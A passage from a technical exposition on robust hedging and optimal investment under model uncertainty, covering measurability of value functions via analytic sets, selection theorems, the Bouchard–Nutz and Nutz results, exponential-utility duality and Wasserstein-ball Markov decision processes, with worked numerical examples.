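The argument uses the convexity of the one-step sets, and the theorem can fail without it. Suppose the current price is 100 and the set contains only two models, one in which the next price is certainly 120 and one in which it is certainly 80. Every nonzero holding loses money under one of them, so there is no arbitrage. Hedging the excess of the next price over 110 costs 5. But neither model has expected price change zero, and the only probability measure absolutely continuous with respect to a point mass is that point mass. So $\mathcal{Q}$ is empty and the supremum is $-\infty$.

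### Why the martingale measures have an analytic graph

Let $\mathcal{Q}_t(\omega)$ be the set of one-step martingale measures after $\omega$. A measure $Q$ belongs to it if the expected price change under $Q$ is zero and $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to some $P \in \mathcal{P}_t(\omega)$. The price recursion is then

$$V_t(\omega) = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_t(\omega)} E_Q\big[V_{t+1}(\omega, \cdot)\big], \qquad V_T = \xi.$$

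Such a recursion preserves upper semianalytic functions if the graph of $\mathcal{Q}_t$ is analytic, but the assumption is about the graph of $\mathcal{P}_t$.

The zero-mean condition on $(\omega, Q)$ is Borel because prices are Borel. Absolute continuity is harder because both measures vary. Bouchard and Nutz use a theorem of Joseph Doob, which gives a single Borel function $D(Q, P; \omega')$ that is the density of the absolutely continuous part of $Q$ with respect to $P$ for every pair of measures.

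We construct $D$ from a sequence of finer and finer finite partitions of the outcome space that together generate the Borel sets. On each cell $A$, we take the ratio $Q(A)/P(A)$, which is a Borel function of the two measures. As the partitions get finer, these ratios converge to the density for $P$-almost every outcome.

It follows that $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$ exactly when

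$$E_P\big[D(Q, P; \cdot)\big] = 1,$$

which is a Borel condition on $(Q,P)$. For example, let $P$ be uniform on [80, 120], and let $Q$ be an equal mixture of $P$ and a point mass at 100. The density is 1/2 at almost every outcome, so its expectation is 1/2 and $Q$ fails the test.

The triples $(\omega, Q, P)$ with $P \in \mathcal{P}_t(\omega)$ that satisfy both Borel conditions form an analytic set. Projecting out $P$ gives the graph of $\mathcal{Q}_t$, so this graph is analytic and hence every $V_t$ is upper semianalytic.

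The proof does not work if prices are only universally measurable. Bouchard and Nutz consider a price change equal to the indicator of a universally measurable set $A$ in the square, with every measure allowed. The histories after which the price can rise then form the projection of $A$, which may not be universally measurable. Boistard and colleagues object that the theory makes strong assumptions (Borel prices and analytic graphs) but yields strategies that are only universally measurable.

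### Choosing the hedge in a larger class

After each history outside a polar set, the one-period theorem provides at least one suitable holding. We still have to choose these holdings measurably. A holding $y$ works at $\omega$ if the shortfall

$$\theta_y(\omega, \omega') = V_{t+1}(\omega, \omega') - V_t(\omega) - y\,\big(S_{t+1}(\omega, \omega') - S_t(\omega)\big)$$

is quasi-surely at most zero. This formula subtracts one upper semianalytic function from another, so $\theta_y$ may not be upper semianalytic.

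But the subtracted function $V_t$ depends only on the history $\omega$, and the projections in this step remove only the next outcome or its distribution. Bouchard and Nutz therefore allow sets that are more irregular in $\omega$ than in the other variable. They start with the σ-algebra generated by the products $U \times B$, where $U$ is a universally measurable set of histories and $B$ is a Borel set of next outcomes. To this σ-algebra they apply the *Suslin operation*. It takes a set $A_{n_1 \dots n_k}$ for each finite sequence of positive integers and forms

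$$\bigcup_{(n_1, n_2, \dots)} \ \bigcap_{k \ge 1} A_{n_1 \dots n_k},$$

where the union is over all infinite sequences. Applied to Borel sets, the operation gives exactly the analytic sets. The larger collection contains these and is also closed under countable unions and intersections.

The shortfall fits into this class, because for any $c$,

$$\{\theta_y > c\} = \bigcup_{r \in \mathbb{Q}} \{V_{t+1} > r\} \cap \{V_t + y\,(S_{t+1} - S_t) < r - c\}.$$

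The first set in each intersection is analytic, and the second is in the σ-algebra we started with.

A 1978 theorem by S. J. Leese then replaces the usual projection and selection theorems. If $\Gamma$ is in the larger collection, its projection onto the histories is universally measurable, and $\Gamma$ has a universally measurable selector on that projection. The theorem relies on the universally measurable sets being closed under the Suslin operation.

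The larger class cannot replace upper semianalytic functions in the recursion. A projection in this class is only universally measurable in the history $(\omega_1, \dots, \omega_t)$. One period earlier, the outcome $\omega_t$ has to be projected out, and the theorem needs Borel sets for that variable. So the recursion first computes all the values in the smaller class, and the larger class is used only to choose holdings, which never enter a later value function.

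### A gap in the selection step, and a repair

To select a holding $y$, Bouchard and Nutz consider the largest expected shortfall $\Theta_y(\omega)$ over all measures that are absolutely continuous with respect to some model in $\mathcal{P}_t(\omega)$ and give the price change a finite mean. The holding works exactly when $\Theta_y(\omega) \le 0$. The function $\Theta_y(\omega)$ is universally measurable in $\omega$ for each fixed $y$, by Leese's theorem, and lower semicontinuous in $y$ for each fixed $\omega$. By a lemma, these two properties imply joint measurability in $(y, \omega)$.

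The lemma is false as stated. Let $E$ be a subset of $[0,1]$ that isn't universally measurable, and let $\theta(y,\omega)$ be 0 if $y = \omega \in E$ and 1 otherwise. For fixed $y$, $\theta$ is 0 at at most one $\omega$, so it is measurable in $\omega$. For fixed $\omega$, it is 0 at at most one $y$, so it is lower semicontinuous in $y$. But $\theta$ is not jointly measurable, because if it were, setting $y = \omega$ would make $E$ universally measurable.

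For bounded claims, a minimax argument closes the gap. Let $K$ be a closed ball of holdings. The expected shortfall is affine in the holding and in the measure, $K$ is compact and convex, and the set of measures is convex, so

$$\min_{y \in K} \sup_{R} E_R[\theta_y(\omega, \cdot)] = \sup_{R} \min_{y \in K} E_R[\theta_y(\omega, \cdot)].$$

Because the minimum on the right has an explicit form, the function of $(\omega, R)$ stays in the larger class. By Leese's theorem, the value is then universally measurable in $\omega$. So for any given ball, the set of $\omega$ for which it contains a suitable holding is universally measurable. The suitable holdings form a closed convex set, and choosing the one closest to zero gives a universally measurable strategy.

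### Joining the periods

With the chosen holdings $H_{t+1}$, each period satisfies

$$H_{t+1}(S_{t+1} - S_t) \ge V_{t+1} - V_t$$

quasi-surely. Adding these inequalities cancels the intermediate values and gives $V_0 + \sum_t H_{t+1}(S_{t+1}-S_t) \ge \xi$. The recursive value is therefore enough capital, so $\pi(\xi) \le V_0$.

It remains to show that $V_0$ doesn't exceed the supremum over $\mathcal{Q}$, which follows by pasting ε-optimal martingale measures as in the previous section. Here the pasted measure must also be absolutely continuous with respect to a single multi-period model in $\mathcal{P}$, so after each history Bouchard and Nutz select a martingale measure together with a model that dominates it. Pasting the martingale measures gives $Q$, and pasting the models gives the required multi-period model. If the price isn't integrable under $Q$, they replace $Q$ by an equivalent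 martingale measure under which the claim's expectation is no lower.

Checking the martingale condition one history at a time is no longer enough if the bank can also buy an option at time 0 but can't trade it later. Suppose the option from the example costs 3. Only martingale measures that give it an expected payment of 3 are consistent with market prices, and these do not form a rectangular set.

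For example, suppose the first price is 104 or 96 with equal probability. One consistent measure has expected payments of 6 after 104 and 0 after 96, and another has 3 after both. Pasting the 6 from the first with the 3 from the second gives an expectation of 4.5, but the market price is 3. A recursion that uses only the stock still gives 7.5 for a hedge the bank can buy for 3. Bouchard and Nutz therefore prove the theorem for stocks first and then add the options one at a time, outside the recursion.

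## What changes when the decision maker also acts

The bank that sold an option only had to cover a fixed claim, so its recursion needed no infimum. An investor who accepts some risk has to compare portfolios by their worst-case expected losses. In every period, the recursion then takes a supremum over models, followed by an infimum over actions, and the infimum need not preserve the class of functions that the supremum preserves.

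### The infimum projects a coanalytic set

Let $f(\omega, a)$ be the worst-case expected loss if the decision maker takes action $a$ after history $\omega$ and $V_{t+1}$ gives the loss from then on. (We treat wealth, or any other state, as part of $\omega$.) The value function is $V_t(\omega) = \inf_a f(\omega, a)$, so for every real $c$

$$\{\omega : V_t(\omega) < c\} = \operatorname{proj} \{(\omega, a) : f(\omega, a) < c\}.$$

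If $V_{t+1}$ is upper semianalytic, then so is $f$, by the same argument as for a fixed loss. The set $\{f \geq c\}$ is then analytic, so its complement $\{f < c\}$ is coanalytic. As Carassus and Ferhoune point out, the projection of a coanalytic set may be neither analytic nor coanalytic. Therefore $V_t$ may be neither upper nor lower semianalytic.

Lower semianalytic functions have the opposite problem. An infimum over actions keeps them in their class, which is why Bertsekas and Shreve use them for a decision maker with one trusted model. But a supremum over models projects the set where the expected loss exceeds $c$, and that set is only coanalytic. A Borel loss belongs to both classes, but a single supremum can take it out of the lower semianalytic class, so the argument can already fail at the infimum in the same period.

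Yu gives the standard counterexample. Let $C$ be a coanalytic subset of the unit square whose projection onto the first coordinate is not universally measurable. Let the loss be 0 if $(\omega, a)$ lies in $C$ and 1 otherwise. This loss is the indicator of an analytic set, so it is upper semianalytic. Its minimum over $a$ is 0 on the projection of $C$ and 1 elsewhere, so it is not universally measurable.

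We can turn this into a two-period problem with a Borel loss. The complement of $C$ is analytic, so it is the projection of a Borel subset $B$ of the unit cube. The decision maker sees the first outcome $\omega$ and chooses $a$. Nature then picks any distribution for the second outcome $y$. The loss is 1 if $(\omega, a, y)$ lies in $B$ and 0 otherwise. Nature can force a loss of 1 exactly when $(\omega, a)$ lies outside $C$, so $V_1$ is the function from Yu's example, which has no expectation under at least one distribution of the first outcome.

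The original problem still has a value. Fix such a distribution $P$ of the first outcome. The worst-case expected loss of a measurable rule $a(\omega)$ is the probability that $(\omega, a(\omega))$ lies outside $C$, which is well defined. The histories $\omega$ for which $(\omega, a(\omega))$ lies in $C$ form a measurable subset of the projection of $C$. If $p$ is the largest probability of any measurable subset of this projection, every rule has a worst-case expected loss of at least $1 - p$. So we can evaluate every plan, but the recursion does not give a first-period value.

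Whether such a set $C$ exists is the earlier question about coanalytic projections, and Yu notes that standard set theory cannot settle it. Nobody can therefore prove from the usual axioms either that this recursion breaks down for some Borel problem or that it never does. To prove within standard set theory that the recursion works, a theorem has to assume something more about the problem.

### Countably many actions

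The simplest extra assumption is that there are only countably many actions $a_1, a_2, \dots$. The value function is then a countable infimum of upper semianalytic functions, which is upper semianalytic. To choose an action, the decision maker can take the first $a_n$ in the list with

$$f(\omega, a_n) \leq V_t(\omega) + \varepsilon.$$

This rule is universally measurable because both sides are, and it exists wherever $V_t(\omega)$ is finite. If there are finitely many actions, we can set $\varepsilon = 0$. The choice between staying and paying to leave, which we added to the two-period tree, therefore causes no difficulty even when there are uncountably many outcomes.

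Randomising over finitely many actions gives a continuum of choices, but if losses are bounded, it is enough to consider the countably many choices with rational probabilities. If no loss exceeds $M$ in absolute value, changing the probabilities of the actions from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ changes the expected loss under every model by at most $M \sum_a |\pi(a) - \pi'(a)|$, and so changes the worst case by no more than that. Rational probabilities therefore give the same infimum as real ones.

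Yu uses the same device for the average value at risk at level $\alpha$, which equals

$$\inf_{z} \Big( z + \tfrac{1}{\alpha} E_P\big[\max(\xi - z, 0)\big] \Big).$$

The infimum can be restricted to rational $z$, so if $\xi$ is upper semianalytic, the average value at risk is an upper semianalytic function of the model.

Unless the loss has some continuity in the action, the infimum over a countable dense set of actions can differ from the infimum over all actions. Suppose the decision maker observes $\omega$ in $[0,1]$, chooses an action $a$ in $[0,1]$, and loses 0 if $a = \omega$ and 1 otherwise. The infimum over all actions is 0 at every $\omega$, but the infimum over rational actions is 1 at every irrational $\omega$. A countable set of actions gives the right infimum only at the values of $\omega$ it contains, so no countable set works for every $\omega$.

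### Convex losses and rational portfolios

Nutz shows that convexity provides enough continuity. An investor with initial wealth $x \geq 0$ trades $d$ stocks and may use only strategies that quasi-surely never lead to negative wealth. Nutz maximises the worst-case expected utility of final wealth, so we write $\ell = -U$ for the loss. In these terms, he assumes that

- $\ell(\omega, x)$ is convex, continuous and nonincreasing in wealth $x$, although it may be $+\infty$ at zero wealth;
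- for each $x > 0$, it is bounded above over all histories;
- it is upper semianalytic in $(\omega, x)$ and bounded below by a constant.

Prices are Borel and nonnegative, the one-step sets are convex with analytic graphs, and the market satisfies Bouchard and Nutz's no-arbitrage condition. Nutz's theorem states that some strategy $\hat H$ then attains the optimum:

$$\sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} E_P\Big[\ell\Big(x + \sum_{t} \hat H_{t+1} \Delta S_{t+1}\Big)\Big] = \inf_{H} \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} E_P\Big[\ell\Big(x + \sum_{t} H_{t+1} \Delta S_{t+1}\Big)\Big],$$

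where $\Delta S_{t+1} = S_{t+1} - S_t$. The lower bound on the loss means that utility is bounded from above. The utilities $-e^{-x}$ and $-1/x$ satisfy this, but $\sqrt{x}$ and $\log x$ do not.

The proof starts from a recursion over rational portfolios only. Set $V_T = \ell$, and for $x > 0$ let

$$V_t(\omega, x) = \inf_{h \in \mathbb{Q}^d} \; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}_t(\omega)} E_P\big[V_{t+1}\big((\omega, \cdot),\, x + h \Delta S_{t+1}(\omega, \cdot)\big)\big].$$

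For negative wealth, $V_t = +\infty$, so a portfolio that risks debt under even one allowed model has an infinite worst-case loss. At zero wealth, $V_t(\omega, 0)$ is the limit of $V_t(\omega, x)$ as $x$ falls to 0. Since $V_t$ is nonincreasing in $x$, this limit is the supremum of the values at $x = 1, 1/2, 1/3, \dots$. Each step therefore combines a Borel change of variables, an integral, a supremum over an analytic graph, a countable infimum and a countable supremum, all of which preserve upper semianalyticity.

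Convexity also passes from one period to the one before. If $h_1$ is nearly optimal for wealth $x_1$ and $h_2$ for wealth $x_2$, then at wealth $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ the portfolio $(h_1 + h_2)/2$ does at least as well as the average of the two nearly optimal values. The average of two rational portfolios is rational, so the restricted infimum is still a convex function of wealth.

Rational portfolios give the same infimum of worst-case expected loss as all admissible portfolios. The worst-case expected loss is a convex function of $h$, because it is a supremum of convex functions. It is therefore continuous in the interior of the region where it is finite, and its infimum over that interior equals its infimum over the whole region. Rational portfolios are dense in the interior, so restricting to them does not change the infimum.

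This argument requires the set of admissible portfolios to have a nonempty interior, and Nutz uses nonnegative prices to ensure this. A stock can then lose at most its current price, so an investor with positive wealth can afford any small enough purchase.

Without a limit on price falls, the argument can fail. Suppose the price changes of two assets are $\sqrt{2}A + B$ and $\sqrt{2}B - A$. Here $A$ is normally distributed and $B$ is, independently, $-1$ or $2$ with equal chances. A portfolio $(h_1, h_2)$ gains

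$$(\sqrt{2}h_1 - h_2)A + (h_1 + \sqrt{2}h_2)B.$$

Only portfolios with $h_2 = \sqrt{2}h_1$ have limited losses, and the only one of these with rational holdings is the zero portfolio. An investor restricted to rational holdings would therefore miss the favourable bet on $B$.

An optimal portfolio may require irrational holdings. Let the loss be $e^{-w}$ at final wealth $w$. Suppose one stock rises or falls by 1, and the chance of a rise is between 0.6 and 0.7. For an investor with wealth 1 who holds $h \geq 0$ units, the worst-case expected loss is $e^{-1}(0.6e^{-h} + 0.4e^{h})$. This is smallest at $h = \tfrac12 \ln 1.5 \approx 0.203$, which is irrational. Rational holdings give losses arbitrarily close to the minimum but never reach it, so the proof uses them only to compute the value function and then searches among all portfolios for an optimal one.

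### Selecting an optimal portfolio

In a single period, the no-arbitrage condition lets us search over a bounded set of portfolios. Nutz first removes redundant portfolios by projecting each portfolio onto the directions in which prices can move. If the remaining admissible portfolios were unbounded, some sequence $h_n$ of them would have lengths tending to infinity. Along a subsequence, $h_n/|h_n|$ converges to a portfolio of length 1. Since $h_n$ never loses more than $x$, $h_n/|h_n|$ never loses more than $x/|h_n|$, which tends to zero, so the limit never loses anything. By the no-arbitrage condition it never gains anything either, so it is redundant. This is a contradiction, because the only redundant portfolio left after the projection is zero.

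On this compact set, a minimum exists if the worst-case loss is lower semicontinuous in $h$, meaning that it cannot jump upwards in the limit of a sequence of portfolios. We use the lower bound on $\ell$ mainly to apply Fatou's lemma under each model, which shows that the expected loss is lower semicontinuous. The worst-case loss is the supremum of these expected losses, so it is lower semicontinuous too. The lower bound also keeps every expectation in the recursion well defined, and it carries over to each $V_t$.

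To choose the minimisers measurably, Nutz considers the function

$$\varphi(\omega, x, h) = \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}_t(\omega)} E_P\big[V_{t+1}\big((\omega, \cdot),\, x + h\Delta S_{t+1}(\omega, \cdot)\big)\big].$$

A portfolio $h$ is optimal at $\omega$ if $\varphi(\omega, x, h) = V_t(\omega, x)$, where $x$ is the wealth from earlier trades. $V_t$ is universally measurable in $\omega$ and continuous in $x \geq 0$, so it is jointly measurable. If $\varphi$ is also jointly measurable, Leese's selection theorem gives a universally measurable choice of $h$.

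Nutz derives the joint measurability of $\varphi$ from its measurability in $\omega$ and its semicontinuity in $(x, h)$, using the lemma of Bouchard and Nutz that is false as stated. *Multiple-priors Optimal Investment in Discrete Time for Unbounded Utility Function* (Blanchard and Carassus, 2016) identifies the error and repairs the lemma by adding a convexity assumption, which $\varphi$ satisfies.

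If the function can be infinite, the repaired lemma also requires that the region where the function is finite have an interior. If we replace the value 1 by $+\infty$ in the counterexample from the hedging proof, the function becomes convex in $y$ but is still not jointly measurable. This is possible because, for each $\omega$, it is finite at no more than one $y$. When the region does have an interior, the values of a convex, lower semicontinuous function at rational points determine it, and joint measurability follows. In Nutz's problem, $\varphi$ is finite for every positive wealth and every small enough purchase of stocks, so the repair works outside a polar set of histories.

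We then build the strategy forwards, choosing an optimal portfolio in each period for the wealth at hand. Write $X_t$ for the investor's wealth at time $t$. Under this strategy, every model $P$ satisfies

$$E_P[V_{t+1}(X_{t+1})] \leq E_P[V_t(X_t)],$$

so the worst-case expected loss is at most $V_0(x)$. To show that no other strategy does better, fix one and let nature choose an $\varepsilon$-worst model after each history, given the wealth and the portfolio at that point. These choices depend measurably on the history because compositions of universally measurable maps are universally measurable. They give the opposite inequality, up to an error that vanishes with $\varepsilon$. The investor's choices are therefore exactly optimal, although nature's need only be nearly worst.

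### A finite value without an optimal portfolio

If utility is unbounded above, the optimal value can be finite although no portfolio attains it. Nutz constructs an example for every strictly concave utility of this kind. We take $U(w) = \sqrt{w}$, so the loss is $-\sqrt{w}$, and initial wealth 1. There are two stocks, one period, and two models with all their mixtures:

- Under $P_1$, the first stock rises or falls by 1 with equal chances. Independently, the second rises by 2 or falls by 1 with equal chances.
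- Under $P_2$, the second stock does not move. The first falls by 1 with probability $1/2$. Otherwise it rises, with such a heavy tail that the expected square root of the rise is infinite.

If $P_1$ were the only model, the best portfolio would hold half a unit of the second stock and none of the first, because the first stock is a fair bet and adds only risk. But under $P_2$, the second stock is worthless as an investment. The table shows what happens when the investor adds a little of the first stock to half a unit of the second.

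| Units of first stock | Expected loss under $P_1$ | Expected loss under $P_2$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.0586 | −∞ | −1.0586 |
| 0.01 | −1.0606 | −∞ | −1.0606 |
| 0 | −1.0607 | −1 | −1 |

Any positive amount of the first stock makes the expected loss under $P_2$ equal to $-\infty$, so $P_1$ determines the worst case. The investor then wants as little of that stock as possible, but not zero. The worst-case expected loss can approach $-1.0607$ as the holding shrinks, but it is $-1$ when the holding is zero, so lower semicontinuity fails.

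Measurability plays no part in this failure, because the example uses only two models and their mixtures. With a single model, an optimal portfolio exists whenever the optimal value is finite. Nutz also proves that one exists for any set of models if there is only one stock, the optimal value is finite, and utility depends only on wealth and is finite at zero. If utility may also depend on the outcome, existence can fail even with one stock. We get a counterexample by fixing the holding of the second stock in the example above and counting its gain as part of the random utility.

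Nutz gives one multi-period result that allows unbounded utility. It requires bounded prices and a constant $\varepsilon > 0$ such that, after every history, each nonredundant portfolio of length 1 loses more than $\varepsilon$ with positive probability under some model. Together these conditions bound the final wealth of every admissible strategy, so utility is bounded above over the wealth levels the investor can reach.

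### Unbounded utilities

Blanchard and Carassus replace these bounds by integrability conditions. Their theorem covers logarithmic and power utilities and does not require bounded price rises. In terms of losses, the two conditions are as follows:

- For every fixed positive wealth, the expected positive part of the loss is bounded over all models. If the loss depends only on wealth, this condition is unnecessary.
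- Starting from wealth 1, the expected negative part of the loss is bounded over all models $P$ and all strategies whose final wealth is nonnegative under $P$.

The second condition rules out Nutz's example, because a small holding of the first stock has infinite expected utility under $P_2$. But it also rules out some markets unnecessarily. In the hedging example with price moves of up to 20, the price is certain to rise by 20 in each period under one allowed model. An investor who needs to stay solvent only under that model can borrow any amount to buy the stock, so expected utility has no upper bound. Nutz's result for bounded prices covers this market, since the investor in the actual problem must stay solvent under all the models.

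Blanchard and Carassus admit that the second condition is hard to verify, and give a set-up in which it holds. Each model must be free of arbitrage by itself, which excludes models where the price is certain to rise. For every model $P$, let $\alpha_t^P(\omega)$ be a positive number such that every nonredundant portfolio of length 1 loses at least $\alpha_t^P(\omega)$ with probability at least $\alpha_t^P(\omega)$. The price changes and the reciprocals $1/\alpha_t^P$ must have finite moments of all orders, bounded over the set of models. The utility at two fixed levels of wealth must satisfy similar moment conditions.

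These requirements limit how close any model can come to allowing arbitrage. They are plausible for a set of models around one well-behaved estimate, but not for a set defined only by the range of prices.

### Discrete strategies without convexity

Assuming convexity excludes many ordinary problems, since a trader may have to buy whole shares or may pay penalties that start at a certain loss. Neufeld and Šikić (2017), in *Nonconcave Robust Optimization with Discrete Strategies under Knightian Uncertainty*, drop convexity and require the actions to lie on a grid, meaning that if two allowed plans differ in some period, their actions in that period are at least a fixed distance apart. Only countably many actions are then possible, so the infimum of upper semianalytic losses over those actions is also upper semianalytic. Semicontinuity is automatic because a convergent sequence of points on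 the grid is eventually constant.

The total loss may depend on the complete history and on all actions together. This loss is the negative of their objective. They assume that the loss is upper semianalytic and bounded below, and that doing nothing has a finite worst-case expected loss. Under a further no-arbitrage condition, they prove that an optimal strategy exists. Their examples include trading in whole shares, trading that moves the price, and optimal stopping, where the action is 1 until the decision maker stops and 0 afterwards.

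Their no-arbitrage condition concerns very large positions. Roughly, as one scales up any nonzero strategy, the loss per unit must have a positive limit with positive probability under some model. If there are no trading costs and the loss equals minus the trading gain, this rules out redundant assets as well as arbitrage. Two share classes with identical price moves violate the condition, because buying one and selling the other never gains or loses anything. Nutz's projection would replace one unit of the first class with half a unit of each, which a trader in whole shares cannot hold.

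The condition also fails for many traders whose losses are bounded above, and then an optimum may not exist. Suppose a trader with no initial wealth has the loss $e^{-\max(w,0)}$ at final wealth $w$, so any debt gives a loss of 1. A stock rises by 1 with probability 0.7 and falls by 1 otherwise. Holding $n$ shares has expected loss $0.7e^{-n} + 0.3$, which falls towards 0.3 as $n$ grows but never reaches it.

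Carassus and Ferhoune call the restriction to a discrete set rather strong. It seems natural for positions in whole shares, and it excludes nothing when the choice is between stopping and continuing. It is less safe as an approximation to a continuum of actions, because when the loss is discontinuous, the infimum over finer grids need not approach the true infimum, as in the example where only $a = \omega$ avoids a loss.

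### Exponential utility and duality

Bartl (2016), in *Exponential utility maximization under model uncertainty for unbounded endowments*, removes the infimum in another way, by turning it into a supremum. He already states the problem for losses. An investor who faces a random loss $X$ chooses a trading strategy $H$ to minimise

$$\sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \log E_P\Big[\exp\Big(X + \sum_t H_{t+1} \Delta S_{t+1}\Big)\Big].$$

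The plus sign before the trading gains makes no difference, because the investor can replace $H$ by $-H$. Wealth need not stay nonnegative here.

Adding a sure amount to the loss adds the same amount to the criterion, so the value function does not need wealth as a separate argument. Let $W_t(\omega)$ be the optimal value after $\omega$, with $W_T = X$. One step of the recursion is

$$W_t(\omega) = \inf_{h} \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}_t(\omega)} \log E_P\big[e^{W_{t+1}(\omega, \cdot) + h\Delta S_{t+1}(\omega, \cdot)}\big] = \sup_{Q} \Big( E_Q\big[W_{t+1}(\omega, \cdot)\big] - H(Q, \mathcal{P}_t(\omega)) \Big).$$

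On the right-hand side, $Q$ ranges over one-step martingale measures with finite robust entropy. The robust entropy $H(Q, \mathcal{P}_t(\omega))$ is the smallest relative entropy of $Q$ with respect to a model in the one-step set.

Relative entropy is a Borel function of the two measures, so its infimum over an analytic graph is lower semianalytic. The formula subtracts this infimum, and the negative of a lower semianalytic function is upper semianalytic. The sum and supremum on the right side preserve upper semianalyticity, so $W_t$ is upper semianalytic even though the investor chooses from a continuum of portfolios.

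The stock from the example with the irrational portfolio illustrates the formula. It rises or falls by 1, and the chance of a rise is between 0.6 and 0.7. With $X = 0$, the optimal value is $\log(2\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}) \approx -0.0204$. The only martingale measure gives both moves probability $1/2$. Its relative entropy is about 0.0204 with respect to the model where the chance of a rise is 0.6, and about 0.0872 where it is 0.7. The robust entropy is the smaller of these, so both sides of the formula agree.

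Bartl's theorem establishes this duality over all periods, and the existence of an optimal strategy, for every upper semianalytic $X$ that never equals $-\infty$. $X$ may be unbounded in both directions, and the optimal value may be $+\infty$. If the investor can also buy options at the start, duality and existence still hold under an additional bound on $X$ and the option payments. With risk aversion $\gamma$, the formula becomes the supremum of $E_Q[X] - H(Q, \mathcal{P})/\gamma$. As $\gamma$ grows, the entropy term shrinks, and Bartl proves that the value rises to the cost of the cheapest hedge.

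Bartl's result requires exponential utility. It also requires that the market exclude arbitrage after every history, whereas Nutz allows exceptions on a polar set. An arbitrage at a later node can make the value there $-\infty$, which the one-period theorem does not allow. With a single model, one can replace its behaviour at such nodes with a constant price. With a set of models, these nodes may form a set that is only universally measurable, and the same replacement can then leave a graph that is no longer analytic. Bartl considers the stronger condition harmless in applications, because users specify the one-step sets directly, and notes that other authors have since removed it by a different approach.

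None of these methods covers an investor who can hold any fraction of a share and whose attitude to risk changes with wealth. Many people seem to avoid risk above some level of wealth and seek it below, which makes the loss convex above that level and concave below it. The infimum over portfolios with rational holdings can then exceed the infimum over all portfolios, and the exchange of infimum and supremum that the duality relies on may fail. Carassus and Ferhoune prove that an optimal strategy exists for a large class of such investors, but their value functions optimise over all portfolios at once, and they add an axiom to standard set theory to keep these functions measurable.

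## Compactness, continuity and infinite horizons

Working with continuous functions avoids the conflict between the supremum over models and the infimum over actions, because $-f$ is continuous whenever $f$ is. If every value function is continuous, the recursion needs no analytic sets. With suitable compactness, both the decision maker and nature then have exactly optimal choices that are Borel measurable.

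### Berge's maximum theorem

Suppose that every state $x$ comes with a nonempty compact set $\varphi(x)$ of options, which may be actions or models. The set varies continuously with $x$ if two conditions hold whenever $x_n \to x$:

- **Upper hemicontinuity.** Every sequence of options $y_n \in \varphi(x_n)$ has a subsequence that converges to a point of $\varphi(x)$.
- **Lower hemicontinuity.** Every point of $\varphi(x)$ is the limit of some sequence $y_n \in \varphi(x_n)$.

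Claude Berge's theorem states that if $f(x,y)$ is continuous, then so is

$$m(x) = \max_{y \in \varphi(x)} f(x,y).$$

To prove it, let $y_n$ be a maximiser at $x_n$, and pass to a subsequence along which $m(x_n)$ tends to its upper limit. By upper hemicontinuity, a further subsequence of the $y_n$ converges to some $y \in \varphi(x)$, so the upper limit is $f(x,y) \le m(x)$. For the lower limit, let $y$ be a maximiser at $x$ and use lower hemicontinuity to choose $y_n \in \varphi(x_n)$ with $y_n \to y$. Then $m(x_n) \ge f(x_n, y_n) \to m(x)$. Replacing $f$ by $-f$ gives the result for minima.

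The maximiser may be discontinuous in $x$ even when the maximum is continuous. If $f(x,y) = xy$ and $y$ ranges over $[-1,1]$, the maximum is $|x|$, but the best $y$ switches from $-1$ to $1$ at $x = 0$. A companion result, the measurable maximum theorem, shows that the maximiser can be chosen as a Borel measurable function of $x$.

### Two applications in each period

Neufeld, Sester and Šikić (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes under Model Uncertainty*, use Berge's theorem twice in each step of a robust Markov decision process. States lie in a closed subset of $\mathbb{R}^d$ and actions in a compact set $A$. For each state and action there is a set $\mathcal{P}(x,a)$ of models for the next state. With their rewards turned into losses $c(x,a,y)$, where $y$ is the next state, and a discount factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1, one step of the recursion is

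$$TV(x) = \min_{a \in A} \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(x,a)} E_P\big[c(x,a,\cdot) + \beta V\big].$$

Suppose that $c$ and $V$ are bounded and continuous, that $c$ is continuous in $(x,a)$ uniformly over next states, and that the sets $\mathcal{P}(x,a)$ are nonempty, compact and continuous in $(x,a)$ under weak convergence. The expectation is then continuous in $(x,a,P)$. Berge's theorem, applied to the maximization over models, shows that the worst-case loss is continuous in $(x,a)$, and the measurable maximum theorem gives a Borel kernel $P^*(x,a)$ that attains it. Applying both theorems to the minimization over actions shows that $TV$ is continuous and gives a Borel rule $a^*(x)$ that attains the minimum.

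The standard example of such a set is a Wasserstein ball. The distance $W_q$ between two distributions is the $q$-th root of the smallest average of $|x-y|^q$ over all ways of turning one distribution into the other by moving probability mass from $x$ to $y$. The ball of radius $r$ contains every distribution within distance $r$ of an estimate $\hat P(x,a)$. Neufeld and colleagues prove that these balls meet the conditions for bounded losses if $\hat P(x,a)$ has finite $q$-th moments and varies continuously in $W_q$.

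Lower hemicontinuity is less obvious. Suppose the centre moves by a small distance $\delta$. A distribution in the old ball is then at most $r + \delta$ from the new centre, so it may lie outside the new ball. Mixing it with the new centre brings it back inside, and the weight needed on the new centre tends to zero with $\delta$.

A one-dimensional dual formula makes the worst case easier to compute. *Policy Gradient Learning*, the 2026 paper on Wasserstein ambiguity discussed in the first section, takes it from work by Blanchet and Murthy. For losses, it reads

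$$\max_{W_q(P, \hat P) \le r} E_P[V] = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big( \lambda r^q + E_{\hat P}\big[\sup_y \big(V(y) - \lambda |X - y|^q\big)\big] \Big),$$

where $X$ has the distribution $\hat P$. For example, let states lie in $[0,1]$, let $\hat P$ put all its mass at 0.3, and let $V(y) = y^2$, $q = 1$ and $r = 0.1$. Moving all the mass to 0.4 raises the expected loss from 0.09 to 0.16. It is worse to move one seventh of the mass all the way to 1, which uses up the same budget and gives 0.22. The dual formula confirms that this is the maximum, because at $\lambda = 1.3$ the right side is $0.13 + 0.09 = 0.22$.

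When the loss is unbounded, the supremum of the expected loss may not be attained. On the half-line, the $W_1$ ball of radius 1 around a point mass at 0 contains all distributions with mean at most 1. If the loss is $\max(y-1, 0)$, putting probability $1/n$ on $n$ and the rest on 0 gives an expected loss of $1 - 1/n$. The supremum is 1, but no distribution in the ball attains it, because the loss is less than $y$ whenever $y$ is positive.

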